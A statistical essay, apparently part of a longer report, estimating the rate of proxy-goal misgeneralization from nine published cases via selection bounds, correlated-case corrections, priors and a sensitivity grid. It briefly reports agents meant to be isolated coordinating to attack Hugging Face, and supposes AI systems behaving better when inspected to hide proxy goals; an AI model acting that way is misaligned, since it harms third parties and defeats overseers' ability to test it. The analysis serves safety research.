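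The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that make no assumptions about missing outcomes. Suppose researchers publish a share p of the setups they try, and a share q of the published ones end in a proxy. The share among all the setups they tried must lie between

$$pq \quad\text{and}\quad pq+(1-p).$$

The lower limit is the share of setups that ended in a proxy if none of the unpublished ones did, and the upper limit is the share if all of them did. All nine published setups ended in a proxy, so q is 1 and the range is p to 1. If those nine were half of the setups the researchers tried, at least 50% ended in a proxy, and if they were a tenth, at least 10% did.

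These bounds replace the selection ratio with the number of setups people tried, which is a matter of fact. At a rate of 1%, producing nine proxies would take about 900 attempts, which seems a lot for two research groups. Medical researchers can often look up the number of attempts in public trial registries. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) uses such registries to correct for unpublished results. It also describes a method Copas published in 2013, which sets an overall probability of publication and tracks how the estimated effect changes as that probability falls. No such registry exists for goals, so the value of p is a guess.

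Neither r nor p accounts for which setups the researchers chose to try. When people build a game so that the coin always lies at the end of the level, they raise the chance that the system will learn a proxy before training starts. Even a complete record of such experiments might be a poor guide to systems that developers train for other purposes, because it would describe setups built to produce proxies.

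### Nine cases from two research groups

Laplace's rule also treats the nine outcomes as independent given θ. But four cases come from Langosco's group, which adapted all its games from the same suite, and five come from Shah's group, which chose its cases by one set of criteria. If something about a group's methods tends to produce proxies, the outcomes of its cases are correlated and contain less information than those of separate experiments would.

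The loss follows from the variance of an average. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between cases i and j that remains when θ is known. The variance of the average of n outcomes is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\Big(n+\sum_{i\neq j}\rho_{ij}\Big).$$

If the outcomes are independent, the sum is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Dividing the expression in brackets by n gives the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. It was about 7.7 for the six invented environments, so their 60 runs were equivalent to only 7.8 independent runs.

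Groups of four and five contain 4 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 32 ordered pairs of different cases from the same group. With ρ = 0.5 for each pair and no correlation between the groups, the bracket is 9 + 16 = 25, and the design effect is 25/9, or about 2.8. The effective number of cases is

$$\frac{9}{25/9}=3.24.$$

As a rough correction, applying Laplace's rule to 3.24 proxies in 3.24 cases gives 0.81. If all cases from the same group had to have the same outcome, the record would amount to about two cases, and the rule would give 0.75.

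A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that the cases can't test, because nine identical outcomes have no variation to compare within and between groups. It seems reasonable for Langosco's games, which share much of their design. Shah's group drew on more varied material, including two language models and an agent that other researchers had trained, so a lower value may suit their cases. But the two groups weren't fully independent, because Shah's group built on Langosco's earlier paper and repeated its CoinRun experiment. If the correlation were 0.5 between every pair of cases, regardless of group, only 1.8 effective cases would remain.

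Agents that communicate can be far more dependent than this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the agents shared plans and information, their behaviour is close to one observation about such agents, not 1,200.

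### Counting an old case as part of a case

Even if researchers had published every outcome and all nine cases were independent, seven of them would still involve agents in small simulated worlds. A developer about to train a language model to write software may doubt that the proxy rate is the same for both kinds of system.

Medical statisticians have the same doubt when they use trials in adults to plan a trial in children. One of their tools is the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. For nine proxies in nine cases the likelihood is θ⁹, so the discounted version is θ⁹ᵃ. Each old case now counts as a fraction a of a case, and with a uniform prior the probability for the next system is

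$$\frac{9a+1}{9a+2}.$$

The estimate is 0.91 if each case counts fully, 0.85 if each counts as half a case, and 0.66 if each counts as a tenth. If the cases are given no weight, only the uniform prior is left and the estimate is 0.50.

The weights need not be equal. For a new language model, a developer might count each of the two language-model cases as half a case and each of the seven others as a tenth. The total is 1.7 cases, which gives an estimate of 0.73. The weights can also fall with age. If each case starts with a weight of one and the developer halves it with each generation of systems, after four generations the nine cases count as 0.56 of a case and give an estimate of 0.61.

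Little evidence exists about the right weight. The closest comes from Ergun and colleagues, who gave the whole public record of earlier benchmark answers the weight of only two observations. Giving the nine cases together that same weight yields 0.75. But that study concerned success rates on tests, and the right discount for goals could be larger or smaller.

Discounting the cases also makes the prior more influential. Weaker evidence leaves the answer closer to the prior's mean, which is one half for a uniform prior but one tenth for someone who began with one imaginary proxy and nine imaginary intended outcomes. For that person, weighting the cases at one tenth gives 1.9/10.9, or 17%, compared with 53% at full weight. Two people who agree that the old cases deserve little weight can therefore disagree more about the next system than if they gave the cases full weight.

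### A mixture that can abandon the old record

With a power prior, the analyst has to fix the discount in advance. The *robust mixture prior*, also used to borrow from earlier clinical trials, lets new results change the discount. It combines the hypothesis that the old record applies to the new kind of system with the hypothesis that the record is irrelevant and the new kind has its own, entirely unknown proxy rate.

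Suppose a developer wants to estimate the proxy rate across setups for language-model agents and thinks the record is as likely to apply to them as not. The chance that the first such setup ends in a proxy is 10/11 if the record applies and 1/2 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.70.

Now suppose the first setup ends in the intended goal. That had a probability of only 1/11 if the old record applies but 1/2 if it doesn't. The probability that the record applies therefore falls from 0.50 to

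$$\frac{0.5\times\frac{1}{11}}{0.5\times\frac{1}{11}+0.5\times\frac{1}{2}}\approx0.15.$$

Updating both hypotheses on the first setup's intended outcome and averaging them again lowers the probability that the next setup ends in a proxy from 0.70 to 0.41. A second intended outcome would lower it to 0.27. If the first setup had ended in a proxy instead, the probability would have risen from 0.70 to 0.83.

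The old record is easy to overturn under this prior. A power prior that also started at 0.70 would fall only to 0.54 after one intended outcome, and Laplace's rule with all nine cases at full weight would fall to 0.83. Abandoning the record quickly is useful if new systems resemble the old ones in all relevant respects or in none. It is less suitable if they resemble the old ones in only some respects, because the developer may then discard partly relevant evidence after a single lucky result. The developer also has to choose the initial probability that the record applies without help from the nine cases.

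### Whether alignment has base rates at all

Some people would object to all of these corrections, arguing that there is nothing stable to estimate. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals compatible with human values, with commercial aviation, where aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that no such threshold makes sense for alignment because it has no long record of failures, no complete list of ways to fail, and systems that keep changing. No finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might meet.

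The possibility of deception strengthens the objection. Unlike an aircraft part, an advanced AI system might behave better because it is being inspected, so a system with a proxy goal could be recorded as a success. The measured rate of proxy goals would then fall as systems got better at recognising tests, even if their goals didn't improve.

One can accept all of this and still use the cases. Nine cases are far too few to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, which would take about three billion independent trials without a failure at 95% confidence. But many decisions need much less precision. The full release in the previous section was worthwhile only if the probability of a proxy goal was below 9%, and the limited release only if it was below 80%. Weak evidence can affect decisions with thresholds like these, particularly for someone whose initial estimate is near one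 of them.

The cases also show that a proxy can survive training in several games and in at least one language-model task. This holds however selectively the cases were published, because selection can hide successes but can't create failures. Anyone who had been confident that a correct reward is enough to produce the intended goal should have changed their mind, whatever the value of r.

In the same paper, Navaie still asks researchers to quantify their uncertainty with Bayesian or similar methods, and to use structured expert judgement where data are scarce. The defensible part of the objection is that a rate from one generation of systems may not hold for the next, and that a figure such as 0.72 should not be treated as a measurement. To justify ignoring the cases altogether, one would have to argue that they deserve exactly zero weight, which is a strong claim about systems that developers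 still train by adjusting neural networks to increase a score.

### Choosing setups before the outcomes are known

Better data could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would need to choose training setups before anyone knew how they would turn out, include recent language-model agents, and publish every result.

Shah and colleagues suggest counting the features that never change during training, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun. Researchers could list these features, vary them in testing, and report what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. Each feature that made no difference would count as much as one that did. Brown and Young's planned grid of training sequences samples systematically, but it covers only one kind of maze.

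Before training, the researchers would have to record the intended goal, the likely proxies, the situations that would distinguish them and the number of runs. Otherwise they could decide afterwards whether an agent that prefers a yellow gem to a red line has failed. They would also need to draw the setups at random from a list, such as all the training projects a developer has planned for the next year. A hand-picked sample could reintroduce the selection problem even if every result were published.

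Navaie's code of conduct for the field includes registering hypotheses in advance and reporting all results, including null ones. Current practice seems to fall short of this. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that only one met a standard for complete reporting and that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie alone classified the papers.

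A useful sample would contain both old and new kinds of system. Suppose several independent groups, each with its own code, tested 20 randomly chosen setups for small game-playing agents and 20 for language-model agents. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error for each kind would be at most about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 90% but too large to estimate either rate precisely.

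If 6 of the 20 game setups ended in a proxy, selection would be the natural explanation for the early record, because at a true rate of 30% the chance of finding proxies in all nine cases is only about 1 in 50,000. If 18 of the game setups ended in a proxy but only 6 of the language-model setups did, the early cases would have been a fair guide to small agents, and the mistake would have been applying them to language models.

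## How much a few cases reveal about the differences between cases

Even if the setups were a fair sample, people would still disagree about how well a few cases can be used to estimate τ, the spread of true proxy rates between setups. The range of plausible rates for a new setup depends on τ. People who favour hierarchical models expect to estimate it from the cases themselves. Critics say a handful of cases hardly constrains τ, so the analyst's assumption determines how wide the range is. Simulations by medical statisticians, who often have to combine two or three dissimilar trials, mostly support the critics.

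### What τ means in rates

If the log-odds of the proxy rate follow a normal distribution across setups, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, then 95% of setups have log-odds within 1.96τ of μ. When the average rate is 0.5, those setups have rates between 0.27 and 0.73 if τ is 0.5, between 0.12 and 0.88 if τ is 1, and between 0.02 and 0.98 if τ is 2.

The spread matters just as much when the typical rate is high. If a typical setup has a proxy rate of 0.9, almost no setups have a rate below one half when τ is 0.5, but about one in seven do when τ is 2.

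Overestimating τ gives wider ranges, but whether that is cautious depends on the decision. Suppose the typical rate is 0.5 and a developer trains ten systems in one new setup. The chance that all ten have the intended goal is about 0.1% if τ is zero and about 11% if τ is 2. A developer who needs all ten to have that goal would be too optimistic if they overestimated τ.

### Why a few cases measure the spread badly

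Let s be the standard deviation of the log-odds observed in k setups. If researchers knew each setup's exact proxy rate and the log-odds followed a normal distribution, (k − 1)s²/τ² would have a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which would give a 95% confidence interval for τ. The interval would run from 0.52s to 6.3s with three setups, 0.62s to 2.5s with six, 0.68s to 1.9s with nine, and 0.82s to 1.3s with 40.

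So if s is 1 and the average rate is 0.5, results from three setups are compatible with 95% of rates lying between about 0.27 and 0.73, but also with nearly three quarters of rates lying below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Real data reveal less, because each setup's rate is itself an estimate. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a single yes-or-no observation has a standard deviation of at least 2 on the log-odds scale. An estimate from ten runs therefore has a standard error of at least 2/√10, or about 0.63. If τ, the true standard deviation between setups, is 0.5, chance differences between setups with ten runs each are larger than the real ones.

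With only a few studies, the usual formulas often estimate τ as exactly zero. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2015) tested three common estimators on 10,000 artificial data sets modelled on three studies of a treatment for children with liver transplants. When the true τ was 0.75, the estimators returned zero in 45% to 52% of the data sets. With six studies and a true τ of 0.5, they returned zero in 26% to 33%.

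An estimate of zero for τ², the variance between cases, does not show that the cases are alike. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, reanalysed 12 small trials of a therapy that makes smoking unpleasant. All three of their estimates of τ² were zero, and a test detected no differences between the trials. But the 95% confidence interval for τ² ran from 0 to 0.90, so τ could have been as large as 0.95. If proxy rates centred on 0.5, a τ of 0.95 would put the rates for 95% of setups between 0.13 and 0.87.

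### The prediction interval for a new setup

A *confidence interval* for the mean describes where the average of all setups may lie. A *prediction interval* is meant to contain the true rate of one new setup, so it has to include the spread as well. The standard formula, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2009, is

$$\hat\mu\ \pm\ t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Here μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimates of μ and τ from k cases, and SE(μ̂) is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the error in τ̂.

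The next table shows the effect of the multiplier when μ̂ corresponds to a rate of 0.5, τ̂ is 1, and each setup has enough runs for SE(μ̂) to be 1/√k.

| Number of setups | Multiplier | 95% prediction interval for the rate in a new setup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | Below 0.000001 to above 0.999999 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.008 to 0.992 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

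With three cases, the interval excludes almost nothing. With two, it is undefined, because it relies on a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would be zero. Loosely speaking, estimating the mean uses up one case and estimating the spread uses up another, so two cases leave none for judging the error in τ̂.

The multiplier is partly a convention. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that choosing k − 2 has no convincing theoretical basis, and that the popular program metafor uses 1.96 by default. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 0.09 to 0.91 for the three setups in the table, so the three cases would seem to reveal a fair amount rather than almost nothing.

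### How often the intervals are right

The *coverage* of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Researchers measure it by choosing a true mean and spread, simulating thousands of sets of studies, calculating an interval from each set, and counting how many intervals contain the true value. A sound 95% method should have coverage of about 95%. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and higher coverage usually means they are wider than necessary.

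Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings. For each meta-analysis, they calculated a prediction interval, drew the true effect of one new study, and checked whether the interval contained it. The table gives the coverage of the standard formula for studies of equal size. The columns compare the real differences between studies (τ²) with the average chance error within a study (σ²).

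| Number of studies | τ² ten times σ² | τ² equal to σ² | τ² one tenth of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 94.9% | 89.0% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 88.3% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 91.5% |

The formula works with five or more studies if real differences are much larger than the noise. When the two are equal, coverage gets worse between three studies and ten. At three studies, the huge multiplier makes up for a τ̂ that is too small, but the multiplier shrinks quickly as studies are added, while τ̂ is still often too small. A goal experiment with ten runs per setup and a τ of about 0.6 would fall roughly in the middle column.

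Conventional confidence intervals for the mean are also unreliable. With three equal-sized studies and large real differences between them, the 95% interval contained the true mean only 82% of the time. A widely used correction by Hartung and Knapp raised this to 95%.

Partlett and Riley also applied several prediction interval formulas to seven real trials of blood-pressure drugs. They used the differences between the groups before treatment, which should be near zero. The standard formula gave an interval from −0.89 to 0.98. Another formula, which works well for confidence intervals in some settings, gave −40.77 to 40.86 from the same data.

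A better statistical model might make up for having few cases. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, tested models that work directly with counts of events, as the binomial model for training runs does. Small collections matter in practice. Of 40 meta-analyses they took from a German health agency's reports, 21 contained only two studies and ten contained three.

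In simulations with up to ten studies and 2,000 repetitions per scenario, the more elaborate models gave only slightly narrower intervals, and one of them failed to produce an answer 18% of the time on average. Bayesian methods usually had better coverage than uncorrected conventional ones, except in some cases with very large differences between studies. In a few extreme scenarios, coverage of the mean fell as low as 40% for both Bayesian and conventional methods. These exceptions matter for estimating goals because rates near 0 in some setups and near 1 in others are very large differences.

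### What 95% on average can hide

A method can also have the right coverage on average when few of its individual intervals have close to the right coverage. Mátrai and colleagues examined this in 3,024 scenarios, with up to 5,000 simulated meta-analyses in each. They calculated the share of all possible true effects that each interval contained, rather than testing the interval against one newly drawn study.

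The best method on average was a *parametric bootstrap*, which builds the interval from thousands of random draws based on the fitted model. With five studies and large real differences, its intervals contained about 95% of the true effects on average. But 60% of the intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, so the other 40% must have averaged below 90%, and a few contained only 20% to 60%. Someone who calculates a single interval from five cases will probably get one that is too wide, but may get one that is far too narrow.

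Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if the differences between them are small relative to the noise. Partlett and Riley found five studies enough in favourable conditions, and the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for medical reviews, also allows prediction intervals with five or more. The stricter advice suits a developer better, because a developer has one interval to act on and can't average over thousands. But a developer who must decide about a new system still needs a prior, even without reporting an interval, and so has to assume something about τ.

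### Choosing a prior for τ

A Bayesian analyst states that assumption as a prior distribution for τ. The analyst can then compute an interval even with two cases, because the prior supplies information about τ that the data lack.

A uniform prior on how much studies differ can give a lot of weight to very large differences, even though it looks neutral. With an upper limit of 4, it puts half its probability on values above 2, which Friede and colleagues call very large for medical trials. With no upper limit, it needs at least three studies to give a usable answer.

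For years, analysts usually put an *inverse-gamma* prior on τ², mainly because it makes some calculations easy. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2011) argues against it, building on 2006 work by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The prior's density falls to zero as τ approaches zero, so it rules out τ = 0 and pushes the estimate upwards. Yet data can be compatible with τ = 0, since studies with identical true effects still give different results by chance. Röver and colleagues add that the answers tend to be sensitive to the details of the prior, even when the analyst meant it to be uninformative.

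Gelman recommended priors such as the *half-Cauchy*, which peaks at zero, stays nearly flat close to it, and has a long tail. With scale 1, its median is 1, but it leaves a 5% chance that τ exceeds 12.7. The *half-normal* prior is the positive half of a normal distribution, and its scale is that distribution's standard deviation. It has a similar shape near zero but a much shorter tail. Friede and colleagues recommend half-normal scales of 0.5 or 1 for log odds ratios in rare diseases.

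Their liver-transplant data show how much the choice matters. Three studies reported one kind of organ rejection and six reported another. The table gives the value that τ is below with 95% probability.

| Prior for τ | Before any data | After three studies | After six studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.96 | 1.65 | 1.26 |
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 3.80 | 3.37 | 1.85 |

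Three studies barely changed any of the limits. If the limits were spreads of proxy rates around 0.5, 95% of setups would have rates between 0.14 and 0.86 at the upper limit under the narrowest prior, and between 0.001 and 0.999 at the upper limit under the uniform prior. With six studies, the three analysts' limits were closer together, but the largest was still more than twice the smallest.

In the simulations based on the three studies, where the true τ was 0.75, the half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gave intervals for the mean with 94% coverage and an average length of 2.4. The uniform prior gave 100% coverage and an average length of 4.8. This favours the half-normal prior if real spreads are usually about that size. Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average over the values that are likely under the prior, but their coverage can be very poor if the true value is far outside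 that range.

The situation for goals is less favourable than this. Most of the nine early cases supply only one overall outcome each, so for them the third and fourth columns would be the same as the second.

### Medical scales and all-or-nothing goals

The half-normal scales of 0.5 and 1 come from experience with log odds *ratios*, which compare treated patients with a control group in the same study. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, that affects both of its groups, so much of the difference cancels. A proxy rate has no control group, so everything that makes one training setup more prone to proxies than another counts towards τ.

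Goal outcomes also tend towards extremes. Röver and colleagues suggest that, for proportions, an analyst might treat rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 as an extreme amount of variation, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.81 on the log-odds scale. For goals, that much variation looks rather moderate. In the six invented environments, where most of the observed rates were near 0 or 1, the corresponding standard deviation, τ, was about 6.

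| Prior for τ | Probability that τ exceeds 1.81 | Probability that τ exceeds 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.03% | Effectively zero |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 7% | 2 in a billion |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 32% | 11% |
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 55% | Zero |

An analyst who copied the half-normal prior with scale 0.5 from medicine would be all but certain that proxy rates vary less than they would if spread evenly between 0 and 1. A handful of cases would barely change that certainty. The half-Cauchy prior is a better choice for goals because it allows for small spreads without ruling out enormous ones. But a few cases can't shorten its tail much, so the ranges for a new setup remain very wide.

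### When the population has two peaks

Changing the prior for τ does not help if the differences between cases are not normally distributed. The usual reason for assuming they are is that many small, independent influences add up to a roughly normal distribution. Mátrai and colleagues note that critics doubt this reasoning applies to differences between studies. The doubt is stronger for goals, where one influence may dominate. In the maze experiments, whether training often separated the intended goal from the proxy had such a large effect that setups could easily fall into two groups.

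Suppose half of all setups have a proxy rate of 0.02 and the other half a rate of 0.98. On the log-odds scale, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 3.9. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 43% of setups a rate between 0.1 and 0.9, but no setup has a rate in that range.

The normal model makes bad predictions. If a developer trains one system in a new setup and finds a proxy goal, the setup almost certainly belongs to the high group, and a second system trained in that setup has a proxy goal with probability 96%. The normal model gives 81% because it allows for many setups with middling rates, so the first result raises its estimate too little.

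The normal model can represent some U-shaped populations. A normal distribution of log-odds centered on zero has two peaks when converted to rates if τ exceeds about 1.4. But the medical prior, a half-normal with scale 0.5, gives a τ that large only a 0.5% probability. Using this prior with the normal model therefore nearly rules out a U shape before the analyst sees any data.

The critique of normality matters little to someone who wants only the mean or the two ends of an interval. When Mátrai and colleagues simulated true effects from a distribution with two peaks, the coverage of the prediction intervals hardly changed. When Jackson and White replaced the normal distribution with two alternatives in a meta-analysis of 40 studies, the estimated mean stayed at 0.29. But an interval from 0.02 to 0.98 can have excellent coverage even if no setup has a rate between those values, so the shape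 matters when the developer wants to know the chance of a rate below 10%, or how much to learn from a first system.

A small sample can also miss one of the peaks. If the population is split evenly between two groups, three sampled setups all come from the same group a quarter of the time. The observed spread is then close to zero, and nothing in the data indicates that the other group exists. If only one setup in ten belongs to the rarer group, a sample of six contains none of that group 53% of the time. The analyst has to allow for a missing group in the prior, because no formula can recover it from the sample.

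### Learning the spread from many collections

Defenders of hierarchical models can reasonably reply that although a single small collection can't determine τ, thousands of earlier collections show how large it usually is. Röver and colleagues describe a prior for τ that medical statisticians derived from the Cochrane database of reviews. For log odds ratios in general healthcare, this prior gives τ a median of 0.28 and a 95% chance of being below 1.16. It roughly agrees with the half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which did well in the simulations of Friede and colleagues. An analyst with three trials can therefore use evidence from the rest of medicine to set a realistic prior for τ.

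The Cochrane prior's numbers are useless for goals, since it gives less than a 2% chance to a τ above 1.81. The method could still work if researchers had a comparable collection of training experiments. Each meta-analysis would be replaced by a *family* of related setups, such as maze games with different layouts and rewards, or chatbots tuned with different instructions to the human raters. Each family would supply one estimate of τ, and the prior would describe how τ varies across families.

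Suppose researchers chose 40 families before knowing any outcomes, with six setups per family and 20 runs per setup, for a total of 4,800 training runs. At 40 minutes each, the time Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed for their simplified maze, the runs would take 3,200 hours on one graphics processor. Six setups give only a rough estimate of τ for each family, but 40 families together would show which spreads are common and how large they can get. Researchers would have to publish how many runs in each setup produced each goal. Each existing maze study lacks variety between setups, repeated runs or these counts.

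The collection would also need to allow an estimate of the spread between families. A developer whose system belongs to a familiar family can use the spread within that family, but someone training an entirely new kind of system also has to include the differences between families, which are probably larger. For language models, those differences can't be estimated from small game-playing agents, so some families would have to consist of language-model training runs, which cost much more per run. Where an analyst doubts that a learned prior applies, Röver and colleagues suggest a robust mixture prior.

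## A sensitivity analysis on the nine cases

Most of the earlier calculations changed one assumption about the nine cases and kept the others fixed. A *sensitivity analysis* examines the assumptions together. The analyst lists the choices that a reasonable person could make differently, recomputes the answer under each, and reports how much the answer changes and which choices change it.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. An uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the assumptions vary. A sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation each assumption accounts for (70%, for example), which anyone deciding what to investigate next needs to know.

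### One choice at a time or all together

The easiest method is to change one choice from a baseline, note the result, change it back and move on to the next. This misses *interactions*, where the effect of one choice depends on another. With ten numerical assumptions, it also leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, according to Saltelli and colleagues. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, 42% failed to explore the combinations properly.

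Testing only small changes can be similarly misleading. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a check that raises the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1, which slightly strengthens or weakens its influence. For the nine cases, lowering the power on the likelihood from 1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from Laplace's rule only from 0.909 to 0.901. But a developer who doubts the cases' relevance could easily choose a power of 0.1, which gives 0.66. According to the paper, a clean result means only that this check found no problem.

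### Multiverse analyses and specification curves

A single data set often allows many defensible analyses, so psychologists and other social scientists have developed a more thorough procedure called *multiverse analysis*. The researcher lists the options at each step, runs the analysis for every justifiable combination (a *specification*) and reports all the results. Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can often defend such choices on methodological grounds but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

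A *specification curve* is a chart of the results. Its upper half shows the estimates in order of size, and marks underneath show which choices produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied it to a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified five main decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications.

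The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve additional deaths. Most estimates were positive, as the original researchers had predicted, but only 37 of the 1,728 specifications gave statistically significant support for the finding. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for particular alternative analyses, and Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 such letters were possible. Readers could see that the finding was fragile without deciding which critic was right.

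The hurricane result is not unusual. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), only a few of the specifications produced results similar to the original study's.

It is hard to decide which options to include. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications, whose results suggested that research in the field was not robust. A critic replied that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of the statistical methods, and the estimates became more stable once she removed most of the unjustified ones. An analyst can therefore exaggerate uncertainty by including options nobody should accept, or hide it by leaving out options that some people accept. Listing the options before computing anything gives some protection, and Simonsohn's group suggests that researchers register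 their lists in advance.

### Seventy-two answers from nine cases

For the nine cases, five choices matter:

- The starting prior can be uniform, with one imaginary case for each kind of outcome, or Jeffreys, with half a case for each.
- The outcomes can be of two kinds (proxy or not) or three (proxy, intended or something else).
- The selection ratio r can be 1, 10 or very large.
- The effective number of cases can be nine or three.
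- Each case can count fully, as half a case or as a tenth of one.

Each of these options is plausible. A ratio of 10 is at the high end of what medical researchers have found. A very large ratio suits a record that could include only failures, such as the list from Shah and colleagues. Three effective cases is close to the 3.24 that follows from a correlation of 0.5 within each research group. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents in all four of their cases with the same learning algorithm, which is a reason to expect some correlation.

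Multiplying the numbers of options gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. A single formula covers them all. Let W be the effective number of cases times the weight of each, so that three cases at half weight give W = 1.5. Let a be the number of imaginary proxy cases and b the number of imaginary cases of every other kind. As before, q(θ) is the probability that a published case shows a proxy, with r now comparing proxies to all other outcomes. The probability that the next system has a proxy goal is

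$$P=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{a}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,q(\theta)^{W}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,q(\theta)^{W}\,d\theta},\qquad q(\theta)=\frac{r\theta}{r\theta+1-\theta}.$$

This reduces to (W + a)/(W + a + b) with no selection (r = 1) and approaches the prior mean, a/(a + b), when r is very large.

The next table starts from Laplace's rule and changes one choice at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Formula | Probability of a proxy goal |
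|---|---|---|
| None | (9 + 1)/(9 + 2) | 0.91 |
| Jeffreys prior | (9 + ½)/(9 + 1) | 0.95 |
| Three kinds of outcome | (9 + 1)/(9 + 3) | 0.83 |
| Selection ratio of 10 | The integral with a = b = 1, W = 9 | 0.72 |
| Very large selection ratio | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| Three effective cases | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Each case counts as a half | (4.5 + 1)/(4.5 + 2) | 0.85 |
| Each case counts as a tenth | (0.9 + 1)/(0.9 + 2) | 0.66 |

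These eight calculations leave 64 combinations untried. The full grid is below, with the columns in order of the total weight of the record.

| Selection, prior and kinds of outcome | Formula | W = 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, uniform, two | (W + 1)/(W + 2) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| r = 1, Jeffreys, two | (W + ½)/(W + 1) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
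| r = 1, uniform, three | (W + 1)/(W + 3) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| r = 1, Jeffreys, three | (W + ½)/(W + 1½) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| r = 10, uniform, two | Integral, a = 1, b = 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| r = 10, Jeffreys, two | Integral, a = ½, b = ½ | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| r = 10, uniform, three | Integral, a = 1, b = 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
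| r = 10, Jeffreys, three | Integral, a = ½, b = 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| r very large, either prior, two | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| r very large, either prior, three | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The answers run from 0.33 to 0.95. Changing one choice at a time never gave less than 0.50, because reaching 0.33 takes both a very large selection ratio and a third kind of outcome.

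Corrections that are each moderate can also add up. Assuming a selection ratio of 10, three effective cases and half weight for each lowers the estimate from 0.91 to 0.58, given a uniform prior and two kinds of outcome.

### Which choices move the answer most

Saltelli and colleagues describe a measure of influence called the *first-order sensitivity index*. For choice i, it is

$$S_i=\frac{\text{Var}\big(E[P\mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(P)}.$$

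The analyst averages the answers for each option of a choice, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the answers. The result is the share of the variance that settling that choice would remove, on average. The calculation below weights all options of a choice equally.

| Choice | Largest change from 0.91 when varied alone | Gap between highest and lowest average in the grid | Share of the variance |
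|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | 41 points | 30 points | 51% |
| Number of outcome kinds | 8 points | 15 points | 18% |
| Relevance of each case | 25 points | 15 points | 13% |
| Effective number of cases | 11 points | 7 points | 4% |
| Uniform or Jeffreys prior | 4 points | 5 points | 2% |

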